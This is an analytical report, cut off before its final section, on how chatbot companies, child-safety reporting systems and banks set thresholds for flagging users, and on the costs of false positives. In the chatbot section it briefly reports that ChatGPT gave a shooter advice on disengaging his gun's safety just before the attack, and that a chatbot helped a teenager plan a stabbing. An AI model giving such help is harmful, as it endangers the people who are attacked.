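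Some of the planning that attackers reveal to others may also appear in conversations with chatbots. But the study started with people who had carried out attacks, so it can't show how useful such statements are as a warning. That depends on how many other people make similar statements but never attack anyone.

Suppose that over three months, one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 800,000 people, writes about wanting to hurt somebody, and that 400 of them will attack someone soon afterwards. If reviewers recognised 80% of the future attackers and wrongly picked out only 1% of the others, they would select 320 attackers and about 8,000 harmless people, so only 4% of those selected would be attackers. If the company referred just 200 people, it would miss at least half of the 400 attackers even if every referral were correct. All these inputs are invented, and the true numbers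 could be far better or worse, but reviewers face this kind of trade-off whenever violent talk is much more common than violence.

Threat assessors look for evidence beyond the person's words, such as whether the person has weapons, has approached the target, has recently lost a job or relationship, or is preparing for death. A chatbot company sees none of this unless the user mentions it, whereas the police can interview relatives and check gun records. This is an argument for referring uncertain cases to the police, as long as they treat a referral as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

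Mental-health and law-enforcement specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots make it much easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. In an earlier Mother Jones article (2026), a threat assessor with psychiatric expertise described several confidential cases in which the chatbot's role was "pretty incredible". These specialists are well informed, but they mostly see people somebody is already worried about, so they can't say how often chatbots calm a troubled person down or make no difference.

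The Florida State University shooting in April 2025 shows how little time a warning can leave to respond. Chat logs that Mother Jones obtained show that the defendant was lonely and suicidal in the preceding months and felt that women hated him, but a great many people with those feelings never shoot anyone. Less than three minutes before he opened fire, ChatGPT gave him detailed advice on disengaging his gun's safety. By then no reviewer could have called the police in time, so only a refusal by the chatbot could have denied him that help.

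Other attackers gave longer warning. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. Screening has a much better chance in such cases, provided reviewers read the conversations in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

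### How much certainty to require

The families, the province and many officials want companies to report more. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said OpenAI had the chance to prevent the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The case for a lower reporting threshold is that a needless police visit does far less harm than a massacre.

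Others fear what more reports would do to innocent people. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reported conversations to the police. Critics cited by Storyboard18 worry about "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone could trigger such a report by typing threats into another person's account. Clinicians' traditional argument for confidentiality also applies. Huxiu explains that people who expect to be reported may hide violent thoughts, so nobody can help them. Companies would then see fewer warnings.

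A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. A referral is worthwhile if:

chance of an attack × chance that the police prevent it × harm of the attack > chance of no attack × harm of a needless report

If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless report and the police would always prevent it, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. If the police would prevent only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. About 99 of every 100 people just above that higher threshold would not attack.

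A needless report can lead to weeks in custody, as it did for the Brazilian farmer held for 54 days, if he is innocent. People who want more reports tend to assume that a needless one leads only to a short conversation at the door, and that the police can usually prevent an attack. A calm visit by an officer trained in mental health does much less harm than an armed raid, so better policing would justify a lower threshold for reporting. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else who becomes afraid to speak, which could be larger than the harm to the people reported.

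Lawsuits push companies towards over-reporting. Victims' families can sue over an attack that a company failed to report, while someone the police visited needlessly may never learn why they came. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* similarly argues that providers who face liability for any conversation later linked to a suicide will protect themselves with blunt measures, such as repeatedly giving out a crisis number or cutting people off. With violence, the equivalent would be to report to the police anyone whose words might look bad in court.

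### The comparison with therapists

US law largely lets companies decide whether to report threats to the police. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose a user's data in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but Huxiu explains that the act doesn't require any particular safety response. Under its policy, Anthropic normally gives user data to the authorities only when the law compels it to, with an exception for emergencies.

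The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the courts to recognise that OpenAI had a duty to protect potential victims. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a Californian precedent from the 1970s, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A psychotherapist at Berkeley learned that a patient planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the police but didn't warn her, and the patient killed her. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient may seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the attacker.

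OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under Californian law, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. OpenAI may win on the licence point in court, but that wouldn't settle the moral question, because people do confide in ChatGPT and some of OpenAI's staff had read this user's words.

The comparison also has weaknesses for the plaintiffs. A therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and sees a limited number of people, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers among hundreds of millions of users. *Tarasoff* also concerned an identifiable victim, and nobody outside the case yet knows whether the Tumbler Ridge conversations named one. A report to the police in *Tarasoff* did not prevent the victim's death.

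A duty based on what a company knows could also discourage it from monitoring conversations. OpenAI faces these lawsuits partly because it scanned the conversations and had people read them. A provider that scanned nothing would have had no flagged account for the plaintiffs to cite. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring every provider to monitor, but providers would then have to search everyone's private conversations.

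### Why OpenAI doesn't report suicidal users

OpenAI's 2025 statement made an exception for self-harm. TechNadu quotes the company as saying it doesn't refer these cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. Huxiu described the same policy in August 2026. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis lines instead. In May 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature for connecting a user in crisis with someone they have chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

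The exemption is easier to understand given the number of users involved. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company referred one in 100 of them, the police would receive 12,000 referrals a week, compared with about 15 a week for violence. Many of those people would need a friend or a doctor far more than a police officer, and some might stop talking about suicide if they expected the police to come.

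Murder and suicide often overlap, however. The Goldman Sachs analyst described killing his former girlfriend and then himself, the Florida State defendant was suicidal, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself. A reviewer who sees only the suicidal part of such a conversation may send the user to a helpline and miss the danger to somebody else.

### Published rules for referrals

Most new US state laws also focus on suicide. Nearly a dozen states require operators of "companion chatbots", which simulate relationships, to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and point users to help, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. None of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

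A California bill from spring 2026 also covered statements of intent to harm others. Under the version described by the California State Assembly, a companion chatbot would respond to the first such statement with a warning and a crisis number. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do under the operator's own policy.

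If a rule like that applied to ChatGPT, and one in ten of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent triggered a pause, moderators would have to read 120,000 conversations each week while people in crisis waited for a reply. At five minutes per conversation, that is full-time work for about 250 people, not counting any threats to others.

After the shooting, Canadian officials promised to require technology companies to report threats. The measures OpenAI offered in O'Leary's letter were voluntary and included direct contacts with Canadian police and further work on its referral criteria.

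The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a fuller set of rules proposed by New York University's Center on Tech Policy. The proposal separates what a provider does itself, such as ending a conversation or banning a user, from what it reports to the government. A person would review each case, and providers would refer threats of serious violence that are credible, specific and imminent. Providers would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

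Each company would also have to publish a policy for escalating threats and follow it, with privacy protections and no general duty to monitor. The Social Science Research Council adds that accountability would depend on whether the company carried out its policy in good faith. That should reduce the pressure to over-report, because a company that followed a reasonable policy would have some protection even if it misjudged a case.

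A requirement that threats be specific could be stricter than OpenAI's present criteria, which allow a referral even when the user hasn't mentioned a target, method or time. It might have ruled out referring the Tumbler Ridge account, depending on what the attacker wrote. Companies would also need some incentive to keep looking for threats, since a provider with no duty to monitor could follow its policy perfectly and find very little.

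## Child abuse material: reports to the authorities at scale

OpenAI's 200 or so referrals for violence were all voluntary, but federal law requires US companies to report sexual material involving children when they find it. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that serves as the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 reports for the same six months.

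### Known images, new images and text

Most of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The company computes one for each image a user uploads and checks it against a list of hashes of known abuse images. Changing a single pixel completely changes an exact hash, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Perceptual hashes catch more copies, but they occasionally match an unrelated image.

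A wrong image on the list would also cause false matches. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that its analysts check an image or video at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Hash matching can't find images that nobody has listed, and those may show a child who is in danger now. For new material, companies use classifiers that estimate whether a picture shows a child and whether its content is sexual. They can misclassify a picture of a young-looking adult or a toddler in the bath.

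When Apple tested a perceptual hash in 2021, it found three false matches among 100 million harmless images. A classifier with the 0.1% false-positive rate from the earlier chatbot example would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. If 100 known abuse images were mixed in and both methods caught them all, precision would be about 97% for hash matching and 0.1% for the classifier. Real image classifiers may have a false-positive rate much lower than 0.1%, but it would have to be about 33,000 times lower to match the hash.

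Text is harder still to judge, because an abuser, a survivor, a novelist and a worried parent can all describe the same act in similar words. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, may look like ordinary friendliness until late in the exchange. A conversation with a chatbot often doesn't involve a child, so a reviewer has to guess whether the user is describing something real.

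Anthropic's breakdown for the first half of 2026 shows how few of its reports fall outside the two image methods:

| Basis of report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | 254 | 2% |

The last row is the difference between Anthropic's total and the sum of its categories. None of these figures is an error rate.

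OpenAI doesn't split its total by method. It filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about which chatbot people misuse more, because the companies differ in how many users they have, what their products can do and how they search.

### Why companies report when in doubt

A company must report suspected abuse material, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking once it becomes aware of it, but the law doesn't require the company to search for it. If the company does search and finds something, it can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly failing to report it, but it faces no comparable penalty for a mistaken report made in good faith. A similar imbalance in penalties leads banks to over-report suspicious payments.

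A report therefore means that a company has seen something that may be illegal, but it may include few other details. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, said in court that the law requires companies to report but largely lets them decide what information to include (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*).

Changes in the law also change the counts. In 2024, Congress made it compulsory to report enticement and trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the new requirement. On its *Data Insights* page, NCMEC warns against treating report totals as a measure of how common a crime is or how many children were abused.

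### How many reports the police can use

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information for the police to work with, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little detail, or if the imagery is viral and many people have already reported it.

NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals, which the police could in principle act on, and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the number of reports it received by about 2 million, so some reports were presumably counted twice. Referrals were 88% of the reports received, or 81% of the sum of the two categories. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

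One company's reports can distort the totals. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of them, and these contained nothing the police could act on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that none of Amazon's submissions included a location or a suspect. NCMEC's annual report now puts the AI-linked total at more than 400,000, apparently because it excludes Amazon's reports. Using the first figure to measure AI-related abuse would have overstated it almost fourfold. More than 12,000 of the remaining reports concern abuse images found in training data, so they have no suspect among an AI company's users either.

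NCMEC also names companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC says Amazon and X.AI improved markedly in early 2026.

Even usable reports can overwhelm investigators. NCMEC traced 1.9 million of the 2025 reports to a particular US state. If each took an hour to assess, about 950 people would have to work full-time for a year before any full investigation began.

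### The complaints about Meta

Investigators' frustration became public in early 2026, when New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta went to trial. McNulty testified that she had written to Meta in 2023 that law enforcement did not find its reports credible. Around that time, she said, about two-thirds of the specialist US units for internet crimes against children declined to accept Meta's tips. New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

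Some of these useless reports were not detection errors. McNulty said Meta kept reporting viral images and memes. Someone who shares an abuse video as a sick joke, or to express disgust, may well be sharing illegal material, so the software can be right to flag it even if the report doesn't lead to anyone who has abused a child. Other reports concerned illegal files on hacked accounts but identified only the original owner, who was the wrong suspect.

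Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed the federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting. The law reasonably explains the reports of memes, because a company that has seen illegal material can't withhold a report on the grounds that the police wouldn't want it. But it poorly explains the missing details, since the law allowed Meta to provide them. McNulty acknowledged that Meta's reports had improved over the previous two years or so.

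Letting software decide what to report can create more work for the police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four images because of hash matches, without any employee looking at them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening the files. If a company has someone check each file before reporting it, investigators can open it without a warrant, but that person has to view the abuse material.

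### "Not criminal" and "false positive"

German figures best show what happens when reports reach another country. In 2024, the police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC and found 106,353 of them, or 52%, relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the federal criminal police and the commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023.

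Some of the other 48% of reports probably were false positives, such as holiday photos of children on a beach. Others may show material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. Critics of scanning sometimes present the whole 48% as the system's error rate, which may overstate it. The police assess whether a report is "relevant" before they investigate a suspect, so the label does not mean that anyone was guilty.

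The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained Irish police figures for 2020 that separate the categories better. Of 4,192 reports from NCMEC, the police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. More than two-thirds fell into neither group. The error rate was therefore 11% if only the false positives count as errors, or 80% if every unconfirmed report does. The council also found that the police had kept files on people they had cleared.

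### A father's photos for the doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone backed up the photos to Google, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photos, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his phone company. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

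The photos were new, so hash matching couldn't have flagged them. Google used a classifier for new images and had people check what it flagged. The classifier was presumably correct that the photos showed a child's genitals, but they were harmless because of why they were taken, which neither the software nor the reviewer could determine. Mark explained the reason in his appeal, which Google rejected.

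Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. In clearing him, the police saw far more of his private life than the original photos had exposed. Google still refused to restore the account.

Google defended its decision, telling Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment. Even if the reviewers' suspicion was reasonable at first, it is hard to see what justified keeping the account closed after the police had investigated and cleared him. The law required Google to report suspected abuse but not to ban the account permanently, and a ban should have required much stronger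 evidence than a report.

### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Six months after Google disabled Mark's account, Apple announced a design that would probably never have flagged him. It planned to use only hash matching to check photos that US users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare each photo with the list before uploading it and attach an encrypted record of the result. Apple wouldn't be able to read those records until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

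Apple assumed one false match per million photos, more than 30 times the rate in its test. For a user with 100,000 harmless photos, and if errors are independent, the chance of reaching the threshold by accident would be:

| Matches required | Chance of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 214 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 30 | less than 1 in 10⁶² |

A service with a billion such users would wrongly flag about 95 million of them if it set the threshold at one match, but only about 77 people if it set it at five. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion per year. On these assumptions, a threshold of 30 matches would meet that target even for a library of more than five million photos.

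In practice, errors cluster, as they do with chatbot flags. Someone who takes a burst of 30 nearly identical photos may get 30 false matches if one of them resembles a listed image. This is probably the best reason for a threshold that looks far too cautious in the table. A threshold would also work much less well with a classifier, because a father whose first photo of his son's infection looks suspicious will probably take several more that look suspicious too.

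Apple's design lowered recall. It would have missed someone with 29 known abuse images, and anyone whose images were all new. Apple accepted this to avoid looking at nearly everyone else's photos.

The main objection, which the threshold didn't address, was that Apple would be putting a search tool on people's own phones. Critics feared that governments would demand additions to the list, such as political images. Within weeks, researchers also extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and made harmless pictures that produced matching hashes. Apple planned a second, separate hash check to catch such pictures. It postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

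### The EU dispute over private messages

The European Union is having a similar argument about messages between people. Its privacy rules generally forbid providers to search private messages, but a temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed after 3 April (eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*). In July the EU restored it until April 2028, except for end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, where only the sender and recipient can read messages (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

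Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. The Council, which represents the member states, wants to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to known material and particular users, and to require a judge's permission, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

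As of 2 December there was no deal, although the talks were due to finish on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, that the rules on voluntary scanning should no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow providers to scan messages on the user's device before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to do with photos.

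Supporters of scanning can point out that a child in an abuse video often can't ask for help, and that a match may be the first sign that the person sharing the video has committed a crime. If the police need a suspect before a judge will allow a search, they may never find that person. The Bundestag paper notes that a considerable share of the cases German police solve already depends on NCMEC's reports. Europol's director expressed grave concern about investigations when the exception was about to lapse (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*), and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, has urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

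Opponents object to searching the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, argues that courts would strike down any law that permits mass surveillance. The bar association adds that such surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law.

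The error rates support the Parliament's limit to known material, because extending scanning to grooming would mean relying on error-prone classifiers that read text. But even perfect hash matching requires searching everyone's pictures, so better accuracy can't satisfy someone who thinks a search needs prior suspicion. A compromise that allowed matching known images without suspicion and required a judge's order for anything else would address the errors but not this objection.

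If the talks fail, the temporary exception will keep voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages legal until April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently do it.

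## Bank alerts for fraud and money laundering: how thresholds are set

Banks were searching the records of millions of innocent customers for a few wrongdoers long before AI companies were. They generally run two systems. One screens for payment fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, where the customer is usually the victim. The other screens for money laundering (hiding where criminal money came from), where the customer is the suspect. A bank soon learns whether a fraud alert was right, but seldom learns whether a laundering alert was.

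### Why fraud alerts get answers

When someone uses a customer's card to buy a $300 phone at three in the morning, the bank's software scores the payment almost instantly. If the score is fairly high, the bank can text the customer to ask whether she made the payment. She knows the answer and has good reason to tell the truth, because it is her money. Her reply settles the alert and gives the bank a labelled example to improve its classifier. If the bank misses a fraud, she will probably spot it on her statement and dispute it. Some customers dispute payments they did make, and others confirm a payment because a scammer has talked them into it, but the bank can still estimate both precision and recall within weeks.

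Anti-money-laundering software alerts banks to patterns such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which US banks must file a routine report. An investigator reads each alert. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury that shares the reports with law enforcement. The bank must not tell customers about these reports, so they can't correct them.

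A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association. The association lobbies for lighter rules, but government auditors found a similar gap. According to Money Laundering News, they found that FinCEN can't connect its data on searches of the reports to the outcomes of cases.

Banks therefore use other measures to adjust their thresholds. The consultancy Protiviti (2023) warns against relying only on the share of alerts that become suspicious activity reports (SARs), and suggests also considering how much auditors and regulators criticise the system. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate on behalf of large banks, says that examiners focus on what they can count, such as alerts generated and SARs filed. A bank can score well on these measures without catching many launderers.

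### The cost rule

If a bank knew the probability that a case was real, it could work out when to act. Call that probability p. Acting on a harmless case has an added cost, C_FP, and failing to act on a real one has a cost, C_FN. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

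p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The table applies the rule to a confirmation message and to an account closure, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost if the case is harmless | Cost of not acting if it is real | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the customer about a $300 payment | $0.50 | $300 | 0.17% |
| Close the account, with no other safeguard | $5,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Close the account when its payments are already on hold | $5,000 | $1,000 | 83% |

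The message is worth sending even if the customer made the payment herself in almost 599 of every 600 such cases. Closing the account requires far more certainty, because an innocent customer may be unable to pay rent or receive wages. If holding the payments already prevents nine-tenths of the harm, as assumed in the last row, closing the account prevents only the remaining $1,000, so the bank should be even more certain before taking that step.

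A customer with a 5% chance of being a fraudster should therefore get a message but keep the account. If the bank used 0.17% as its threshold for everything, it would close the accounts of many people who were almost certainly innocent. If it used 83% for everything, it would hardly ever send a message.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. If it ignores the customer's $5,000 loss and counts only its own $200 in lost profit, the threshold in the last row drops from 83% to 17%. About five in six customers just above that threshold would be innocent.

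The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, meaning that about five of every 100 cases scored at 5% turn out to be real. A bank can check this for card fraud from customers' replies and disputes, but it mostly can't for money laundering.

### How many alerts investigators can read

Staff time sets a second limit. If 5,000 alerts a day pass the cost rule and investigators can read only 1,000, they need to choose the ones where an hour's work prevents the most harm, which may not be those with the highest scores. A 2% chance of stopping a $1 million transfer is worth $20,000, while a 40% chance of stopping a $50 transfer is worth $20. If staff work through the queue in order, they will miss the cases they don't reach, however much harm those involve.

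Some cases also take much longer than others. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, studied 11 banks for a 2020 report. One bank spent less than two hours on each report about customers who split up cash deposits to stay below $10,000. Another bank spent about 80 hours on each of two cases of possible fraud involving older customers.

At the banks that recorded their time separately, GAO attributes about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reports (SARs) to monitoring and investigation, and 7% to completing and filing them. Official estimates can overlook that earlier work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a bank survey that found the average SAR took 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

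### From transactions to investigations

There is no official count of the transactions US banks screen or the alerts they raise. The best figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their own lobby group. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At a bank with both rates, about one alert in 625 would lead to an inquiry.

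GAO describes a community bank where a smaller share of alerts led to suspicious activity reports (SARs). In 2018 the bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. It spent roughly $4,100 per SAR, or about $5 per alert.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which has the newest official figures, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) from all types of filer in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. This total is uncertain, because Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also uses FinCEN data but gives just over 4.1 million for the calendar year. The three-month difference between the two periods is unlikely to explain a gap of about 700,000.

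How many suspicious activity reports (SARs) investigators use depends on what counts as use. FinCEN said in 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs, while sources told BuzzFeed News that most are never read. The FBI told GAO that its computers search every report, so part of the disagreement may be over whether an automated search counts as reading. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, but a search may find nothing useful.

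A stricter measure is whether a report starts a case. Of the investigations that the US tax agency's criminal division opened that year, 11.7% began with a bank filing of some kind, usually a SAR. This doesn't show what share of SARs were useful, because it is a share of investigations. In 88.6% of the division's new cases, there was at least one filing about the main suspect, but this is weaker evidence because banks and other businesses also file 21.5 million routine cash reports a year.

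According to FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, about 20,000 SARs concerned people the FBI was investigating, or roughly 0.4% of the year's total. The true share of useful SARs must be higher, because other agencies use them too and a report may matter only years later, but nobody has published a figure for precision.

### The claim that 90–95% of alerts are false

Articles about money-laundering software often state that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's blog, attributes the range to the accounting firm PwC. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* attributes the 95% figure to Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. Neither attribution leads to a published dataset, and the claim appears to have no sound source.

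The lobby group's survey is the nearest substitute. If each SAR came from one alert, 96% of the alerts in the survey didn't lead to a report, and neither did 99.9% of those at the community bank GAO examined. However, several alerts can contribute to one SAR, and some SARs start when an employee such as a cashier notices something suspicious, without any alert.

The 96% is the share of the software's alerts that investigators dismissed, and none of these figures measure how many alerts were wrong. A flowchart from PwC (2019) illustrates the industry's usage, in which a bank treats an alert "as a false positive" and does no further work if an investigator considers it not suspicious. Nobody knows how often the investigators were right. Some of the alerts they dismissed may have been real laundering, and many of the alerts that became SARs may have concerned innocent people.

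### The "crying wolf" model

Penalties help explain why banks file so many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that watches for laundering and a government that decides where to investigate. The bank can send a report or stay silent, but it can't convey exactly how strong its suspicion is. The government fines the bank if it later uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for a needless report.

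Suppose one transaction in 100 is laundering, and the bank's monitoring classifies 90% of both laundering and legal transactions correctly. A transaction that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks normal has a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that the government would uncover the truth about 74% of reported transactions and 1% of unreported ones.

The bank will report even a normal-looking transaction if:

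chance it is laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

If each report costs $100, the bank reports every transaction once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. With a lower fine, it reports only transactions that look suspicious, and the government catches about 67% of the laundering. When the bank reports everything, each report has the same 1% chance of involving laundering as a random transaction, so the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate. Under Takáts's assumptions about the cost of investigating, the government would then catch only about 9%, the same as if the bank did no monitoring.

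A fine that is too small also fails, because the bank would rather risk paying it than monitor. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, the fine has to be at least about $230,000.

The collapse is so sudden partly because the bank in this model sees only two kinds of transaction. Real banks see many degrees of suspicion, so higher fines would probably dilute their reports gradually. Takáts recommends smaller fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The fee would discourage banks from filing extra reports, which make the others less informative. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught.

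### Evidence for and against it

Takáts found a pattern in US data that fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed many more SARs, but federal money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks seemed to be filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". The warning is good evidence of defensive filing. The decline in prosecutions is much weaker evidence, because it covers only a few years and began before FinCEN levied any of these fines, although other penalties were already rising.

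Studies of Italy disagree. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, examined reports from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They conclude that needless reports probably increased while missed cases fell. They inferred the fall from a theoretical model because nobody can count undetected laundering.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is stronger evidence about the effect of pressure because the method separates it from changes that affected all banks. The result is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting.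 Italian inspectors may not have pushed banks past the point where reports lose their value.

Computers also weaken the analogy with the boy who cried wolf. The villagers had to respond to every cry, but a million reports about other people don't much slow a detective who searches a database for one suspect. In FinCEN's latest survey, about 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replies that investigators will always value more free information, and argues that these searches should require a warrant. Even if extra reports add little work for the police, they place more innocent people's finances in a government database.

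### Customers who lose their accounts

A suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't oblige a bank to close an account, but a cautious bank may close it anyway. In 2023 The New York Times reported on hundreds of customers whose banks had shut their accounts with little or no explanation. We can't tell from these cases how often banks are wrong, because banks rarely give their reasons and customers with something to hide may not disclose it.

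An honest restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash every night can look as if it is avoiding the $10,000 reporting threshold. A lawyer at Adams & Reese recalls that many suspicious activity reports (SARs) rested largely on cash activity or on conduct that was unusual but lawful. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, was the subject of a false report.

Some customers lose services without triggering any alert, so a count of false alerts misses them. GAO found that the banks it studied limited some higher-risk products and services to keep compliance costs down. The banks in the lobby group's survey classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, but at the median bank only about 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR. If a bank with that rate dropped all its high-risk customers, it would drop about 16 it had never reported for every one it had reported.

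### Changes to the reporting rules

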